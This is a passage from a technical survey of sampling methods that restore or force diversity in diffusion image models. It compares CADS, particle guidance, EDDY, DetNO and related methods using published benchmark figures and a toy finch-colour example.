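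Often nobody has labelled u. Huang (2026), in *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering*, tries to recover it by looking for training pairs that contradict each other. Two examples contradict each other if their conditions are almost the same but their outputs are far apart, which makes this ratio large:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}{\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert}.$$

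If two conditions differ by 0.01, the ratio of output difference to condition difference is 200 for outputs of +1 and −1, but 10 for two shades of black that differ by 0.1. The method picks a few random examples as the first members of the clusters. It then takes the other examples one by one and puts each in the cluster where its largest ratio with any member is smallest. One network learns to predict the cluster from the condition, and another learns to predict the output from the condition and the cluster.

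Huang tested this on artificial data in which every condition had five or ten valid outputs, each produced by its own fixed random network. The error is the squared distance from the prediction to the nearest valid output. These are the results for the larger network with the most data:

| Extra label | Error, five branches | Error, ten branches |
|---|---|---|
| True branch | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cluster found by the method | 0.19 | 0.24 |
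| Random label | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| None | 1.33 | 1.53 |

The clusters removed most of the averaging. Random labels helped little, as in the SubFlow experiments. But the evaluation always used the most probable cluster, so the tested system gave one output per condition. Its error would be just as low if it always followed the same branch. Drawing the cluster from the predicted probabilities would restore variety, but how often each branch appears would depend on how well the clusters match the branches.

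That match was loose. In the test with ten branches, the most common branch made up only 36% of a cluster on average. This may be less harmful than it sounds, since a cluster can follow different branches for different conditions without pairing any one condition with conflicting outputs. The error also didn't fall steadily with more data. For five branches, it rose from 0.31 to 0.40, then fell to 0.19.

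The method compares every pair of examples. This is easy for 2,500 examples, which need about 3 million comparisons, but ImageNet would need some 800 billion. Class labels are also a problem, because all pictures in a class have the same condition, so the ratio would divide by zero. Huang avoids this in the artificial data by adding a little noise to the conditions and leaves real data for future work.

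### Detail in captions

For text-to-image models, the obvious finer condition is a more detailed caption. *GRADE* (2024) measured how evenly 12 such models spread their outputs over attributes that the prompt doesn't specify. The average entropy was 0.57 over several prompts for the same concept and 0.44 for single prompts, which the paper considers low. For single prompts, 87% to 97% of the distributions had a default attribute value that dominated the outputs. The paper attributes the low diversity to training captions that leave out such details.

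This could happen if people mention only what is unusual. Suppose captions never mention black heads but mention red ones two times in three. Then 12.5% of the pictures captioned just "a Gouldian finch" would show red heads. A model could learn the distribution for that caption perfectly and still draw far too few red-headed birds.

More detail in the prompt reduces variety. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) compared long prompts with versions cut to their first sentence or first three sentences, using six pictures per prompt. The Vendi score fell as prompts got longer in every model tested. An ideal model would show the same trend, because each informative detail rules out some pictures, so the decline alone isn't evidence of a fault.

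The usual compromise is to train on long captions and have a language model lengthen the user's prompt. *i1* (2026) found that this gave the strongest results in its experiments on captions, even on tests whose original prompts are short. But the language model then chooses u, so if it turns every request for a Gouldian finch into "a black-headed Gouldian finch on a branch", red-headed birds are excluded before the image model runs. *T-DIG* (2026) lets the user state in ordinary words what should vary, whereas earlier systems fixed this in advance.

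### Restored and forced variety

The sampling methods start from a model that has already lost some variety, usually through guidance. In Jin and colleagues' model, guidance of strength 3 lowers the share of red-headed finches from 30% to 11%. A method *restores* variety if it brings that share back towards 30%, and *forces* variety if it pushes outputs apart regardless of how common each kind is in the data.

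A diversity score keeps rising until the two colours are equally common, so it rewards making the rarer colour more common even after it passes the correct 30%. Entropy reweighting and training penalties for ignoring the noise input can also make the rarer colour too common.

A sampler that draws several outputs together can add some variety without distorting how often each kind appears. In a batch of two finches, it could draw one bird of each head colour 60% of the time and two black-headed birds 40% of the time. The colours would then differ more often than in independent draws, but each bird would still have a red head 30% of the time. If mixed pairs made up more than 60% of batches, red heads would appear more than 30% of the time.

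### Adding noise to the condition

Condition-annealed sampling, or CADS, hides the condition at the start and reveals it gradually. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2023), in *CADS*, replace the vector that represents the condition with

$$\hat c=\sqrt{\gamma(t)}\;c+s\,\sqrt{1-\gamma(t)}\;n,$$

where n is fresh random noise, s sets its strength and t runs from 1 to 0 during sampling. At first γ is 0, so the network receives only noise. Then γ rises in a straight line to 1, and the last steps use the true condition. In most experiments they also rescale the noisy vector to its original mean and standard deviation, which keeps sampling stable but costs a little variety.

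The next table compares ordinary sampling with CADS at the same strong guidance. DeepFashion is a small collection of photographs of people, and the condition is the person's pose.

| Condition | FID | Precision | Recall | Vendi score per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class | 20.8 → 9.5 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.62 | 5.1 → 8.0 |
| Pose, DeepFashion | 16.4 → 7.7 | 0.90 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.48 | 1.0 → 2.3 |
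| Caption, Stable Diffusion | 49.5 → 44.2 | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.25 → 0.37 | 4.8 → 6.4 |

Without CADS, the pose model produced practically one picture per pose. Using less guidance would also produce some of the gains from CADS, but CADS helped at moderate guidance strength too. DiT-XL-2 had an FID of 2.27 at its usual guidance strength of 1.5, and CADS lowered this to 1.70 at strength 2. Recall rose from 0.57 to 0.64, while precision fell from 0.83 to 0.77.

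The idea resembles guidance schedules that hold guidance back early in sampling. Sadat and colleagues tested such a schedule on ImageNet, and it did no better than an FID of 18.4 and a recall of 0.39, so the random changes to the condition seem to matter as well.

The effect of CADS on prompt following depends on the model. Sadat and colleagues found the same CLIP score with and without CADS on Stable Diffusion, while class accuracy on ImageNet fell from 98% to 96%. Vinograd, Achituve and Fetaya had worse results with newer models in *Diverse Sampling in Diffusion Models with Divergence-Free Particle Guidance* (2026). On FLUX.1-dev, a request for a chef's display of ingredients and pastries produced photorealistic pictures without a chef, and some showed burgers. On SDXL and FLUX.2-klein, they found no noise setting that added variety without a large loss of prompt following.

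### Samples that repel each other

Corso, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Particle Guidance*, generate a whole batch at once and make its members push each other apart. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the noisy pictures in the batch, and let S(yᵢ) be the score that the sampler would normally follow for picture i. Particle guidance replaces this score with

$$S(y_i)-\alpha\,\nabla_{y_i}\sum_{j}k(y_i,y_j),\qquad k(y_i,y_j)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}{h}\Big).$$

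The similarity k is close to 1 for pictures that are almost alike and close to 0 for very different ones, and h sets the distance scale. At each step, the sampler computes the similarities, moves every picture along its usual path, and adds a push away from the others, scaled by α. The sampler can also measure distances using the features of a trained network, which worked better than comparing coarse versions of the pictures.

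In tests with four Stable Diffusion pictures per caption, particle guidance mostly produced less similar pictures than independent sampling at the same CLIP or aesthetic score. It also improved a model that predicts the stable three-dimensional shapes of a molecule. With particle guidance, the model found 77.0% of the known shapes, up from 72.7%, and 68.9% of its outputs matched a known shape, up from 55.2%. Repulsion suits this task because chemists often need every stable shape, including those the model would rarely generate.

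Vinograd and colleagues found visible damage when they used stronger repulsion. The push acts on every picture even when the batch is already varied, so it drives them all away from realistic ones. Their alternative, EDDY, moves the samples with a circulating flow that brings as much probability into each region as it takes out. They prove that such a flow adds no variety if the samples start out independent. EDDY therefore begins by removing the batch average from the starting noise:

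$$\tilde\varepsilon_i=\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}\,\big(\varepsilon_i-\bar\varepsilon\big).$$

Each noise input keeps its normal distribution, but the inputs in a batch now tend to point in different directions. With two pictures, one input is exactly the negative of the other. This reaches the 60% limit in the one-number finch example, because inputs below −0.52 lead to red heads and two opposite inputs can't both be below −0.52. On real image models, changing the starting noise this way had almost no effect by itself. EDDY's variety comes from combining this change with the flow and, to a substantial extent, from errors caused by the sampler's large steps, so a more accurate sampler might produce less variety.

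The next table compares the methods on FLUX.1-dev at similar levels of variety, with four pictures per caption. Similarity is measured between pictures for the same caption using DINOv2 features, then averaged.

| Sampling | Similarity (lower is more varied) | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.707 | 20.5 | 25.6 |
| Particle guidance | 0.568 | 46.1 | 24.4 |
| EDDY | 0.564 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
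| CADS | 0.575 | 27.9 | 22.5 |

Particle guidance worsened FID the most, and CADS worsened prompt following the most. But Vinograd and colleagues computed FID against pictures from the ordinary sampler instead of real photographs. Restoring modes lost through guidance would also raise this FID, so a higher value need not mean a worse match with the data.

### Choosing the starting noise

Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, change only the noise from which sampling begins. Their method, DetNO, draws noise for a batch and runs the network once on each input to predict a clean picture x̂. These predictions are blurry, but they already show the rough layout and main colours. DetNO shrinks each one to a coarse grid, scales it to length 1 and computes the similarities K between all pairs, using an exponential formula like the one in particle guidance. It then adjusts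 the noise, usually in three small steps, to reduce

$$-\log\det(K+\epsilon I)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert\hat x_i-\hat x_i^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 .$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, and x̂ᵢ^ref is the prediction from the original noise. The second term keeps the new predictions close to the original ones. Sampling then proceeds as usual.

The determinant measures how much space the batch fills. For two pictures with similarity r, it is 1 − r², so it is zero if they are identical. It pushes them apart about seven times more strongly at a similarity of 0.9 than at 0.5, while a plain sum of similarities would push equally hard at both. For larger batches, the determinant is also close to zero when one picture is nearly a combination of the others, even if no two are alike.

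The table compares ordinary sampling with DetNO. ImageReward predicts human preference.

| Model | Vendi score (maximum) | Precision | Recall | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.74 → 4.80 (5) | 0.70 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
| SDXL | 2.86 → 2.89 (3) | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 0.78 → 0.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 4.25 → 4.40 (5) | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.52 → 0.54 | 1.05 → 1.01 |

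The gains were small but consistent, and average similarity within a batch fell by 14% to 19%. CLIP scores barely changed. Generating a batch with Stable Diffusion 3 took 17.8 seconds instead of 16.3. Without the term that keeps predictions near the originals, the method produced cartoon-like pictures and corrupted colours.

The determinant itself explains little of the improvement in batches of five. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a plain sum of the same similarities, the Vendi score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 4.802 to 4.801. DetNO's pictures did have some practical benefit. Adding 16 of them to one real photograph per class raised a classifier's accuracy on pet breeds to 54.2%, compared with 52.2% for ordinary generated pictures. With eight real photographs per class, the difference disappeared.

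*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) also works on the starting noise. On prompts ranging from 21 to more than 500 characters, its method raised the Vendi score, which measures variety, and left the CLIP score, which measures how well images match the prompt, unchanged. So even detailed prompts leave room for some variety that ordinary sampling doesn't produce.

### Aiming at rare pictures

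Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, deliberately look for unusual members of a class. They take the older form of guidance, which uses a separate classifier, and reverse its direction. Because this alone leads to unrealistic pictures, they add a second push based on the predicted clean picture x̂. If μ and Σ are the mean and variance of the next sampling step, the new mean is

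$$\mu-a\,\Sigma\,g(y)+b\,\Sigma\,g(\hat x),$$

where g is the direction, scaled to a standard length, in which the classifier becomes more confident of the requested class. A larger a gives more unusual pictures and a larger b more realistic ones.

On 64 × 64 ImageNet images, recall rose from 0.629 for the unguided model to 0.670, but FID doubled from 2.08 to 4.23. A milder setting reached a recall of 0.652 and an FID of 3.04. An earlier method that needs extra trained networks had the highest recall, at 0.681, and an FID of 5.70. For larger images, Singh and colleagues show only a few examples from three classes.

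Reversing the classifier's push forces variety by deliberately making rare pictures more common than they are in the data. It may also miss some rare pictures, because the pictures that are hardest to classify aren't always the rarest. If many other birds have black heads, a rare red-headed finch is easier to recognise than a black-headed one, and the reversed push would lead away from it.

### Tests of how often each mode appears

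Counting how often each variant appears is the direct way to tell restored variety from forced variety. Among 1,000 independently generated finches, a correct model would give about 300 red heads, with a standard error of 14 or 15. Khilar made such a count for the classes of CIFAR-10. His results and those of SubFlow showed that FID and recall can't replace it.

Lee and colleagues tested DetNO on an artificial distribution with 80% of the data in eight inner clusters and 20% in eight outer ones. Guidance alone produced samples only in the inner clusters, while DetNO reached all 16. But they don't report how many samples landed in the inner and outer clusters, so we can't tell whether DetNO kept the 80/20 split.

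Vinograd and colleagues tested EDDY on five equally common clusters, in batches of five. Independent samples reach an average of 3.36 clusters per batch, and EDDY reached more. They also took one sample from each batch and found no significant difference from independent sampling in its distance or angle from the nearest cluster centre. The same was true of particle guidance. Neither check shows which cluster a sample belongs to, and repulsion should not favour any cluster in this test, because the clusters are equally common and arranged in a ring. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that particle guidance with a fixed repulsion formula doesn't preserve the distribution of each sample, and they describe how to train a version that would.

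Even a method that perfectly preserved each sample's distribution would preserve the distribution produced by guidance. If guidance has lowered the share of red heads from 30% to 11%, such a method can spread them more evenly across batches but can't restore their share to 30%.

CADS can change these shares, but there is only indirect evidence that it moves them in the right direction. With CADS, FID against real ImageNet photographs fell by more than half under strong guidance, which suggests that much of the added variety was really in the data. CADS could still move the shares too far. Suppose the sampler in Jin and colleagues' model ignores the condition until noise level 1 and then uses guidance of strength 3. The early steps move samples toward the mean of all images, 0, instead of the finch mean of 0.4, and about 38% of the birds end up with red heads.
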